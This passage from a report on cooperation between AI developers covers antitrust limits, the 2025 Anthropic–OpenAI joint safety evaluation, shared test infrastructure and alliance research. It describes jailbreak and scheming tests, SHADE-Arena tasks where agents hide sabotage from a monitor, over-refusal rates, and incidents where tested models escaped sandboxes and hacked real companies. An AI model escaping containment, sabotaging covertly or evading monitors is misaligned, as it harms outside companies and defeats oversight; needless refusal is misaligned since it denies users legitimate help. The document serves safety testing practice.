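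On the same day as Lehane, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, which sounded to him like "moat digging". He described this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He was criticizing the combination of the two requests, so his remarks have little bearing on whether exchanging red-team findings is legal.

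Ferguson's suspicion fits what he had said a month earlier. In August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A slowdown would reduce the releases he took as a sign of health, so developers that want his support would have to explain why that would benefit anyone besides themselves.

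Other officials took roughly the same view of what the law allows. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law had room for safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. On 17 September he said that none had asked for one, though the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, his predecessor under President Biden, said that genuine safety cooperation needed no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq.

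Outside lawyers and critics mostly agree about the easy cases. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are much more hostile to the companies and call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but they also propose a way to hold safety talks. The developers' best reply is that a cautious company may avoid even lawful cooperation if a mistake could make it liable for triple damages. Clearer guidance would address that worry without an exemption.

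A "waiver" also wouldn't stop customers from suing, because the Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue but can't create an exemption from the law. Four consumers sued within about a week of Amodei's essay, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

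The consumers have a difficult case because they have to show an agreement, and executives who each praise caution may simply hold the same opinion. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Public statements can still be risky, however. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A chief executive who says "we will slow down" takes less risk than one who says "we will slow down if Google does".

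In early October AI companies went further than Amodei's original wording by approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a much narrower bill that would let developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. As reported, the senators' bill would help with the first row of the table but not the last.

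The agencies don't appear to have granted a waiver or issued new guidance since then. In November Amodei proposed setting speed limits through legislation. This would avoid the problem because companies that obey a legal limit haven't agreed on one with each other. American law also generally protects competitors that lobby the government together, even for a law that would help them.

Under the existing Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether an AI slowdown would qualify. The attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose,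 and the administration would have to want the slowdown.

### Safeguards for joint meetings

Developers that meet to discuss lawful subjects still need to keep the conversation from drifting into unlawful ones. The usual precaution is to write an agenda in advance, have a competition lawyer approve it and attend the meeting, and keep minutes. The lawyer needs enough technical knowledge to notice that asking "when you'll next need the test servers" amounts to asking for a launch date.

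An independent third party can hold the raw data, but when there are few partners, its summaries can reveal individual results. If company A scores 60 on a test and learns that the average for A and B is 70, it can work out that B scored 80. With only two or three partners, it is better to report only whether each model passed, or to test models that are already on sale.

Staff who take part in joint research should not also set prices, plan launches or sell to customers. Keeping these roles separate is harder for AI developers than for large drug companies, because members of a small safety team may also help decide whether a model is ready for release. A developer can let them read a report on a weakness in a rival's model but keep them out of any discussion of the rival's schedule. Each company should also decide for itself whether to repair, delay or withdraw a model, and record its reasons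 at the time. If it delays a launch, that record could show that it did so because of a failed test, not a promise to a competitor.

Open admission criteria reduce the risk of unlawful exclusion. A group that shares jailbreaks only with companies that can keep them secure should apply the same requirements to Cohere as to Google and explain any refusal in writing. A requirement of "leading commercial scale" would be hard to justify, because a company's size has little to do with whether it can keep a jailbreak secret.

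These precautions make a lawful project easier to defend, but they can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. They can also delay urgent warnings, so partners should have their lawyers approve a standard form for red-team findings in advance. An engineer could then send any warning that fits the form without waiting for legal advice, even at night. If someone at a meeting starts to discuss launch dates anyway, the others should object, have the objection recorded and leave if the discussion continues. A company that stays and says nothing may later have trouble proving that it didn't agree.

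## Running a joint evaluation and sharing test infrastructure

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran what OpenAI called the first major safety-testing exercise between AI labs. Both companies have replaced the tested models several times since, so the scores are of little use for judging which company is safer today. But both described their methods and mistakes in unusual detail, and later partners can learn from those descriptions.

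### How the exercise worked

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025).

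All six models were already on sale, so the companies didn't have to show each other unreleased products. But the tests came too late to affect the models' launches.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their ordinary paid developer APIs, so neither had to hand over a copy of a model. The access wasn't quite equal, because OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's software supported best. Partners can avoid such surprises by comparing what each API reveals before they choose their tests.

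Each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. These filters are separate from the model and block dangerous requests or answers, so they would have interfered with the tests. Because they were relaxed, the results describe the models themselves and don't show how often a user of ChatGPT or the Claude app would have received a harmful answer.

The companies used tests they already had and changed them as little as possible. This saved work but caused most of the difficulties in comparing the results.

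Anthropic thanked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, along with three people at OpenAI, for facilitating the exercise. Neither company explained what he did. Apollo had also helped OpenAI design some of the tests it ran on Claude. If two developers running a later exercise want a go-between to settle disputes about results, they should choose one that hasn't designed either side's tests.

The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the risk of a serious misunderstanding. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, both reports appeared on 27 August, the same month that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so some of the findings were already out of date. The seven-week gap between testing and publication was long for this industry, though short by academic standards.

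### What the companies found

The table gives a selection of the results.

| Test | Design | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse (Anthropic) | About 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns, plus 250 of 80 turns | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 | The scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts |
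| Factual questions (OpenAI) | Questions about people and other facts, without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes | Models can usually look such facts up |
| Jailbreaks (OpenAI) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models | Grading errors probably explain most of the gap |
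| Scheming (OpenAI) | 13 scenarios, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the two companies' models | Most scenarios targeted OpenAI's own smaller reasoning models |

In Anthropic's misuse test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that rarely refuses requests played the user and invented the setting. Ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation. It was not told which model it was scoring, though in rare cases the model named itself. If the conversation counts are per model, as they seem to be, the test produced 52,000 messages per model, half of them from the model under test, so partners should agree in advance not to train on the results.

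GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped the simulated users plan attacks or make drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 was at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. This finding is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor.

However, the finding didn't hold for every test. o3 was too cautious in about 4% of the misuse conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic also had Sonnet 4 question each model in 50 investigations of about half an hour each, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models in these. Anthropic ranks o4-mini with o3 in its summary, but in the section on the simulated conversations it lists o4-mini among the models that did worse than Claude on many measures.

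The refusals are also hard to interpret. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 answered far more often. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right, but one answers 90 of 100 questions and the other answers 30. The first makes 45 mistakes and the second makes 15. Someone looking for a lawyer's phone number may prefer the first model, while someone checking a drug dose should prefer the second. The test also became almost trivial when models had web access.

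### Why neither company ranked the models

OpenAI warned that it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Anthropic also prioritised broad impressions over precise ones. Each company knew its own models better and had more access to them, and their test software favoured some models over others.

An AI agent uses a tool, such as a file search, by sending a request in a fixed format. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer special mechanisms for these requests. In many of its tests, Anthropic instead made the models write the requests as ordinary text between tags, a method it had developed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 clearly got these requests wrong in roughly 6% of their transcripts, and the rate was somewhat higher in transcripts where they tried to use a tool. Most often, the model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without sending a request.

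Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose two models would each take a harmful action in 20% of runs, but broken tool requests prevent the second from doing anything in 15% of its runs. The second model's measured rate would then be 17%. On a test of honesty, the same fault could make the model look worse, because a judge might count it as a lie when the model announces a request that never appears. Extra runs would repeat the error and make the false difference look more certain.

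Bowman and colleagues thought the errors complicated their most elaborate tests, such as those for deception and self-preservation, but didn't substantially change the results on misuse or flattery. This seems reasonable, since a model can give advice to a criminal without using any tools.

OpenAI's tests had their own biases. For one test, human testers had found conversations that got particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed the same conversations to Claude. If testers keep 100 attacks because they worked on one model, that model will fail all 100. A rival with as many weaknesses, but different ones, might fail only 30 and look much safer. Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar behaviour may have been biased against Claude instead, because Anthropic built them around Claude's known problems.

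Testing two models under identical conditions can still be unfair. OpenAI's interface lets a business give a model instructions in a "developer message", which Claude's interface lacked, so OpenAI left these messages out to make the comparison more direct. When it restored them in a test where the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Partners therefore must decide whether to compare models under identical conditions or under the conditions in which customers use them. Testing models as customers use them is usually more relevant to safety, but it requires help from the company that made the model.

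### Checking whether the software caused the difference

A tester can start by giving each model some harmless tasks in the same software. If a model fails many of those, its score on the harmful tasks means less. Anthropic did something similar with SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent has an ordinary job and a harmful side task to hide from a monitor. Claude models succeeded at the hidden sabotage more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to how capable the models were in its software, which didn't preserve their hidden reasoning between turns.

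To correct for this, Anthropic divided each model's success rate on the hidden, harmful tasks by its success rate on the ordinary ones. If one model completes 60% of the ordinary tasks and 12% of the harmful ones, and another completes 30% and 6%, the ratio is 0.2 for both. The first model is more dangerous in practice, but it isn't better at sabotage relative to its general ability. The correction is rough, since a hidden task may take more steps than an ordinary one and be affected more by broken tools.

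A better check is to run both models in both companies' software. The figures here are invented and show how often each model takes a harmful action.

| | A's test software | B's test software |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 10% | 14% |
| B's model | 16% | 9% |

If A published only the first column, B's model would look much worse. With both columns, each model looks safer in its own company's software, and the averages are 12% and 12.5%. The partners could say with some confidence that most of the apparent difference came from the software. If B's model had been worse in both columns, they would have better evidence of a real difference, though both sets of tests could still share a bias.

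Difficult tasks probably cause more tool errors, so deleting the runs with errors would leave mostly easy runs for a model that makes many errors. The tester should report results with and without those runs and investigate if they differ much.

Testers also need to check the grading. In its jailbreak test, OpenAI used an automated grader that often marked polite refusals as failures. In one example, a landlord wanted to turn away families, and Claude Opus 4 responded by listing lawful ways to choose tenants. The grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models.

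Anthropic's judge was a Claude model, so it might have given higher scores to answers in Claude's style even without being told which model wrote them. Partners can test for this by having each company's judge score the same 200 conversations and asking people to read the ones the judges score differently.

### What it cost, and whether anyone repeated it

OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run". Anthropic stressed that direct coordination took substantial logistical effort and often benefited from expertise with unfamiliar models. It expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing.

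These verdicts are compatible because OpenAI was describing the work of running tests, much of which was sending prepared prompts to Claude, while Anthropic was describing the whole collaboration. Anthropic's own testing also took more labor, because its staff reviewed many of the long simulated conversations. Neither company published how many hours or how much money it spent, so a developer planning a similar exercise can't budget from their reports. A trial with one model and one test would give a better estimate.

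The benefits are just as hard to measure. OpenAI said Anthropic's results mostly confirmed the priorities it already had, though some tests covered situations it hadn't concentrated on, such as a model reporting its owner's wrongdoing. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in Claude and improved its own tests. It also reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better at resisting misuse, but didn't attribute the improvement to OpenAI's findings.

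Neither company appears to have published a second joint evaluation, with the other or with another frontier developer, though they may have run one privately. Both have continued to work with the evaluator METR, whose *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also ran exercises from February to March and from August to October to assess developers' risks. An evaluator that already works with both companies may be a better choice for regular testing, and occasional joint evaluations could add tests that only a rival has.

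Developers can also test a rival's public models without the rival's help. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates simulated conversations much like those in the joint exercise, and tried it on 14 models from several companies. But in such tests the outside filters stay on, and nobody at the rival checks the results for mistakes before publication.

### Shared software and common benchmarks

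Both companies wanted better shared tools after the exercise. OpenAI thought more standardized "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to a test, would make the next exercise easier. Anthropic was preparing to release SHADE-Arena and other test materials for anyone to use.

Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does much of what OpenAI asked for. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. The tester can switch from Claude to GPT by changing a setting, and Inspect sends tool requests in the form each company's interface expects. If Anthropic had used such a framework throughout, it would probably have avoided many of the errors it found in its tests of GPT-4o and o3. A framework can't remove every bias, though, because the tester still writes the instructions and may have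 learned to write them for one company's models.

For every result, partners also need to record exactly what they ran, including the model version, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, because all of these affect the score. A rival can't reproduce a result just from knowing that it was run in Inspect. With these records, partners can check a surprising finding in hours instead of weeks.

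A common benchmark goes further by giving every developer the same questions, which makes results easier to compare. But developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models can then score well without being safer. One answer is to keep some questions secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark but withholds those it uses for official scores. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testbed in July 2026 that also uses data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

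Testers who send secret questions through a developer's ordinary interface expose them to that developer. In the 2025 exercise, every question OpenAI put to Claude passed through Anthropic's service. Anthropic could in principle have saved the questions and trained Claude to answer them, though there is no evidence that it did. A partner whose tests are valuable or contain dangerous information about viruses needs stronger protection than a promise from the developer.

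### Hiding the model and the test from each other

One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted so that the computer's owner can't read it, and that can prove which program it is running. Company A loads its encrypted model, and company B loads its encrypted test. Both inspect and approve the program that will run the test. The enclave releases only the output they agreed on, such as the percentage of dangerous requests the model refused, so B never gets the model and A never sees the questions.

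In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK institute. They used GPT-2, a small, old public model, so the trial showed that the method can work but not that it is practical for a frontier model running on many chips. An agent that needs dozens of tools and hours of computing time would be even harder to seal in.

Releasing only a score can hide grading errors. OpenAI discovered its grader's errors by reading Claude's answers. If an enclave had released only the final percentages, both companies might have believed that Claude was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it was. A sensible compromise is to have a mutually trusted evaluator read a random sample of the transcripts. A sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects 5% of all transcripts.

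The partners can also give the model and the test to a contractor that runs everything on its own computers. This is simpler and works for agents, but both partners depend on the contractor to set up its computers correctly.

### One fault at four developers

A test environment built by the startup Irregular let Google's and Meta's models reach real companies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did the same in other tests Irregular ran. Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the break-ins were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. This is evidence that a shared supplier can spread one fault through an industry.

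Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Neither side checked every connection before the tests or watched the logs closely enough to notice. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of its 141,006 runs, so reviewing only a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

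The fault went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident, according to OpenAI's account of its outside testing (OpenAI, 2026). If anyone had noticed the fault in April and Irregular had fixed it, Google's break-ins probably wouldn't have happened. The week between Anthropic's announcement and Meta's mattered much less than the three months before it.

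Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July, so Google may have known about its May break-ins for less than two months when a newspaper asked about them in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google hadn't thought the break-ins required public disclosure because they did no harm to the companies. But an early announcement could have helped developers that used other contractors with similar set-ups.

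Irregular was also slow to reveal how far the problem had spread. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the company wouldn't say whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It may have had a duty to keep its clients' names private, but it could have published the number of clients affected.

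A common supplier makes developers' failures more likely to coincide, but doesn't necessarily cause more failures on average. Suppose any test environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If four developers use four separate contractors, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them has a faulty environment, but only about one chance in 160,000 that all four do. If they share a contractor, both chances are 5%. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 either way, but simultaneous failures are worse if the developers were relying on each other's results as a second opinion.

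Sharing can also make a fault easier to find. If each of the four developers has a 20% chance of noticing it in any month, the chance that at least one will notice is 59%. This works only if each developer checks separately, instead of assuming someone else has, and the contractor passes on any warning at once. In Irregular's case, no client seems to have reported the fault until July.

### Containing agents in a shared environment

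The UK AI Security Institute had a different problem in July. It gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't clearly explain the limits on its use. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's test.

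The institute's security monitoring detected unusual activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Irregular's fault lasted far longer, which is a strong argument for monitoring tests while they run. The institute's case also showed that rivals' agents can affect each other, since OpenAI's agent used something the other developer's agent had left on the public internet. Partners that test several models in one place need to clean up after each run, or one company's model may change another's score.

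Experts disagreed about how basic these failures were. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the think tank IAPS told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, suggested that even testers who follow every best practice probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt's criticism fits Irregular, whose environment was open when it should have been closed. Fredrikson's point fits the government institute better, because its staff chose to allow internet access and then had to predict what a very capable agent would do with it.

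Both testers tightened their controls. Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that Irregular had also begun writing a white paper on running hacking tests securely. The UK institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) said the institute had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design before resuming most of its work around the beginning of October.

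Later that month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. The practices include checking monitoring systems, keeping evidence, and verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. The last point matters especially in a joint project, because the partner waiting for results will want to restart as soon as possible. The partners should decide in advance who can stop a test and who must approve resuming it. It's safest to let either partner stop it alone but require both to agree before it restarts.

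Contracts with testers usually cover a single project, which isn't enough when someone discovers a fault months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to find out afterwards whether their tests used a faulty set-up. To make this possible, the contractor has to record the version and configuration it ran, who approved them and what changed. A developer in a joint evaluation should ask for the same right, since it may have altered its safeguards or launched a model because of results that turn out to be invalid.

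Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. A model that seems harmless in a sealed network might do much more damage outside it. Partners could restore some realism by putting copies of common tools and websites inside the sealed network. If they still need to know what an agent can do with a live connection, they can run a few tests with access to a short list of approved sites while someone from each company watches, ready to cut the connection.

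## How cooperation turns into rivalry, and how to notice it

Estimates of how often alliances fail would worry a developer about to sign a contract with a rival, but they depend heavily on what people count as failure. Management writers often claim that about half of all alliances fail. *Interfirm Rivalry and Managerial Complexity* (Park and Ungson, 2001) puts the figure at more than half, and the consultants Hughes and Weiss put it at 60–70%. Ernst, who also advises companies on alliances, estimates that about half succeed and that the average joint venture lasts only five to seven years.

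### What counts as failure

Partners may end an alliance because they have achieved what they set out to do, and one may buy out the other because the business is doing well. An alliance can also last for years without achieving much. Many early studies nevertheless treated the end of an alliance as a failure, partly because it is easier to find out when an alliance ended than whether the partners got what they wanted.

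The failure rate of joint ventures depends heavily on what counts as failure. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, collected data on 82 stakes held by Spanish companies in joint ventures reported in the Spanish press between 1986 and 1992. By February 2002, 54 of the stakes had ended. In 24 cases the partners dissolved the venture, in 25 the company sold its stake, and in five it bought out the other partners. The failure rate is 66% if every ending counts as a failure, but 29% if only dissolutions count.

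Contracts can also make joint ventures look fragile. Many contracts let the partners sell their stakes to each other at set intervals, as Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998) point out in *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*. A venture that ends this way may be short-lived without having gone wrong.

Still, few partnerships seem to end as planned. *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures* (Makino, Chan and colleagues, 2007) found that only about 10% of endings came because the venture had achieved its original purpose. The rest followed changes the partners hadn't anticipated, such as in the market or in their relationship. Some of these endings were probably sensible, because a company that can suddenly buy a part cheaply has no reason to keep making it.

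Success rates also vary a lot between companies, so an overall failure rate is a poor forecast for any one partnership. Heimeriks (2009) found that firms that made extensive use of what he calls integrating mechanisms succeeded 71% of the time on average. Firms that relied on a different set of mechanisms, which seemed to raise their confidence more than their competence, succeeded only 50% of the time. He recommends that managers encourage careful trial and error and deliberately share lessons.

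Two developers planning a two-month joint evaluation need to write down at the start what each wants from it, such as a full report on two models and a repair for every serious weakness, so that they can later judge whether it worked. Without such a list, a developer that got what it wanted may continue the project out of habit, and one that didn't may blame its partner for not doing something it never agreed to do.

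### Joint ventures between competitors

Competition between partners seems to shorten joint ventures. In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, Park and Russo (1996) found that joint ventures in the electronics industry were significantly less likely to survive if the partners competed outside the venture. They didn't count a buyout by one of the partners as a failure, so such buyouts can't explain the result. They also found that the risk of failure peaked in the middle of a venture's life, so a developer shouldn't assume after an easy start that the hardest part is over.

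In *The Stability of Joint Ventures* (1989), the management scholar Bruce Kogut studied how long-term relationships give partners reasons to cooperate and how conditions in their industry can make them rivals. In Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, he described his results for 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States. Partners were less likely to dissolve a venture if they had other agreements with each other, presumably because a quarrel over one would put the rest at risk.

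By this reasoning, Google has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than OpenAI does, because Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. But the same ties could make Google slow to publish a damaging finding about Claude.

In Kogut's data, buyouts were more common in industries with few competitors and in those that grew unexpectedly fast. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Two developers that only exchange reports have nothing to buy out. But if they jointly owned a testing company, one might buy out the other and own the tests that both relied on, so they should agree in advance that the seller can keep using them.

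Adding partners can help when all of them are competitors. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal argued that having more partners normally makes a venture harder to coordinate, but that a group of competitors can achieve things, such as a common standard, that none could achieve alone. Their data supported the idea that the number of partners affects competitors differently from other companies. The sample was small, though, and they expected the benefit to be greatest when partners also sold products together, which developers cooperating on safety shouldn't do.

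Park and Ungson (1997) studied 186 joint ventures in *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation* and found that those between American and Japanese companies outlasted those between two American companies. Cultural distance in general had no effect on how long ventures lasted. This gives an American developer little reason to prefer OpenAI to Mistral just because OpenAI's staff seem more familiar.

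### The learning race

In a detailed 1991 study of nine international alliances, the management scholar Gary Hamel found that partners often had competitive aims as well as cooperative ones, and that some were much better than others at learning from their partners. A company that learned quickly came to need its partner less, which gave it more bargaining power. How much it learned depended on whether it had set out to learn, how open its partner was, and how well it could absorb new skills. *An empirical investigation of joint venture dynamics* (Nakamura, Shaver and Yeung, 1996) also describes substantial exchanges of information between partners in joint ventures.

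Tarun Khanna, Ranjay Gulati and Nitin Nohria explained in 1998 why a partnership can turn into a race. They distinguished common benefits, which all partners get from their joint work, from private benefits, which one partner gets by applying what it has learned to other parts of its business. Safer agents at both companies are a common benefit, while a better coding product that one company builds using its partner's methods is a private benefit.

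Once a company has learned what it wants from its partner, it can collect private benefits without the partner's further help. It then stays only if the common benefits justify staying. Each partner therefore has a reason to learn quickly and to hope that the other learns slowly. Competition is fiercest when private benefits are large compared with common ones.

Suppose developers A and B share their testing methods. Each quarter of joint work brings each developer a common benefit of 4 and a loss of 5 in staff time and exposure. Each can also learn methods worth 10 to its own products. A learns fast, while B learns at a steady rate.

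| Quarter | A's private benefit | A's ratio of private to common benefits | A's gain after costs | B's private benefit | B's ratio of private to common benefits | B's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A does best by leaving after the third quarter, with a total gain of 7. By then B has gained only 3 and has learned 6 of the 10 it could have. B may not expect A to leave, because A is most enthusiastic at the start, when it has the most to learn.

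B could instead let A learn only 2 per quarter. Both would then stay for all five quarters and gain 5 each. Their combined gain is 10 at either pace, so the slower pace mostly affects how they divide it, but the public gets five quarters of joint testing instead of three. Raising the common benefits from 4 to 6 would also keep A in the partnership, because A would still gain 1 in the fourth quarter with nothing left to learn.

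As in the repeated game, a partner that expects to leave soon also has less reason to be honest. B should therefore be most careful with its findings in the third quarter, even though A has behaved well until then.

Khanna and his co-authors added that a company's behaviour inside an alliance depends on its opportunities outside it. A company with many products that the alliance doesn't cover can use what it learns in many places. Developers can limit leakage by narrowing an alliance's scope, but whatever still leaks will be useful mostly outside the alliance, where the partner that lost it gets nothing in return.

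People can easily see a learning race in an alliance that didn't have one. In the 1980s, many Americans complained that Japanese companies had used alliances to rob their American partners. Writing in Chief Executive, Kogut suggested that some of those partners, such as Honeywell in computers and Firestone in tyres, may no longer have been willing to continue on their own. If so, they weren't robbed, and what they got from the alliance should be compared with what they would have got by selling the business outright.

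In a 2000 study, Pierre Dussauge, Bernard Garrette and Will Mitchell looked for signs of learning in more than 200 alliances between competitors. In some alliances, the partners contributed similar things, as when two carmakers built an engine that both needed. In others, they contributed different things, such as one company's product and the other's sales network. Alliances where the contributions differed were more likely to end with one partner taking over the joint business. The researchers didn't measure learning directly, but they interpreted these takeovers as a sign that the partner taking over had learned what it lacked.

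An AI developer's most useful partner is usually a rival whose tests differ from its own. But two such partners also have the most to learn from each other, so their alliance may well be short. The developer can accept that if it learns as fast as its partner. If each masters the other's tests within a year, they can stop sharing methods without leaving either at a disadvantage.

### Samsung and Sony

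Samsung and Sony, two competing electronics companies, set up S-LCD in South Korea in 2004 to make liquid crystal display panels for televisions. The two had worked together on chips and displays since the 1990s, according to NDTV's *Sony, Samsung wind up LCD joint venture*. Samsung owned 50% plus one share, and Sony owned the rest.

Sony had fallen behind in flat-screen televisions and needed a steady supply of panels. Samsung needed money for an expensive factory and a large customer. Each put up roughly half of the $1.8 billion in capital, according to Semiconductor Digest, and the first factory had a planned output of 60,000 panels a month. An industry analyst expected the factory to help cut the average price of a large LCD television from about $8,000 to $1,500 by 2008.

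The companies remained rivals throughout because both used the panels in their own televisions. In December 2004 they agreed to share thousands of patents, but each withheld the picture-processing technology that distinguished its televisions.

Both companies got much of what they wanted. Sony used the panels in its new Bravia televisions, which sold very well at first. Samsung became one of the leading panel makers, and from 2006 it was also the world's largest seller of televisions. Gnyawali and Park (2011), in *Co-opetition between giants*, concluded from the case that cooperation between large competitors is difficult but helps them solve major technical problems. It also prompts other companies in the industry to pair up, they concluded. They found that a company's skill at managing the partnership affects both the size of the common benefits and its own share of them.

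By 2011, prices had fallen enough that it made more sense for Sony to buy panels on the market than to own part of a factory (Kageyama, 2011, *Sony, Samsung dissolve panel joint venture*). Sony's television business had lost money for seven years in a row. In December, Samsung agreed to buy Sony's stake for 1.08 trillion won (about $935 million), and Sony expected a loss of 66 billion yen ($846 million) on the declining value of its investment.

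There had been at least one warning before the sale, when each company withdrew 300 billion won of its capital from the venture. Both played this down, but analysts suggested that their commitment was weakening, according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Samsung and Sony to pull cash out of LCD joint venture*. The analysts were right, though a company may also withdraw money from a healthy venture that no longer needs it.

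The story only partly fits a learning race. Samsung ended up with the factory and the stronger television business, as a fast learner might. But the partner that has finished learning should be the one to lose interest, and here Sony left while Samsung paid nearly a billion dollars to continue alone. Sony's losses also spanned almost the whole venture, so they don't show that Samsung first learned from Sony and then beat it.

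The sale did not end their cooperation. Sony agreed to keep buying panels from Samsung, and their new agreement let them continue joint engineering work on them, according to Semiconductor Digest (2011). A researcher who counts endings would record S-LCD as another terminated joint venture, although it supplied both companies with panels for seven years.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

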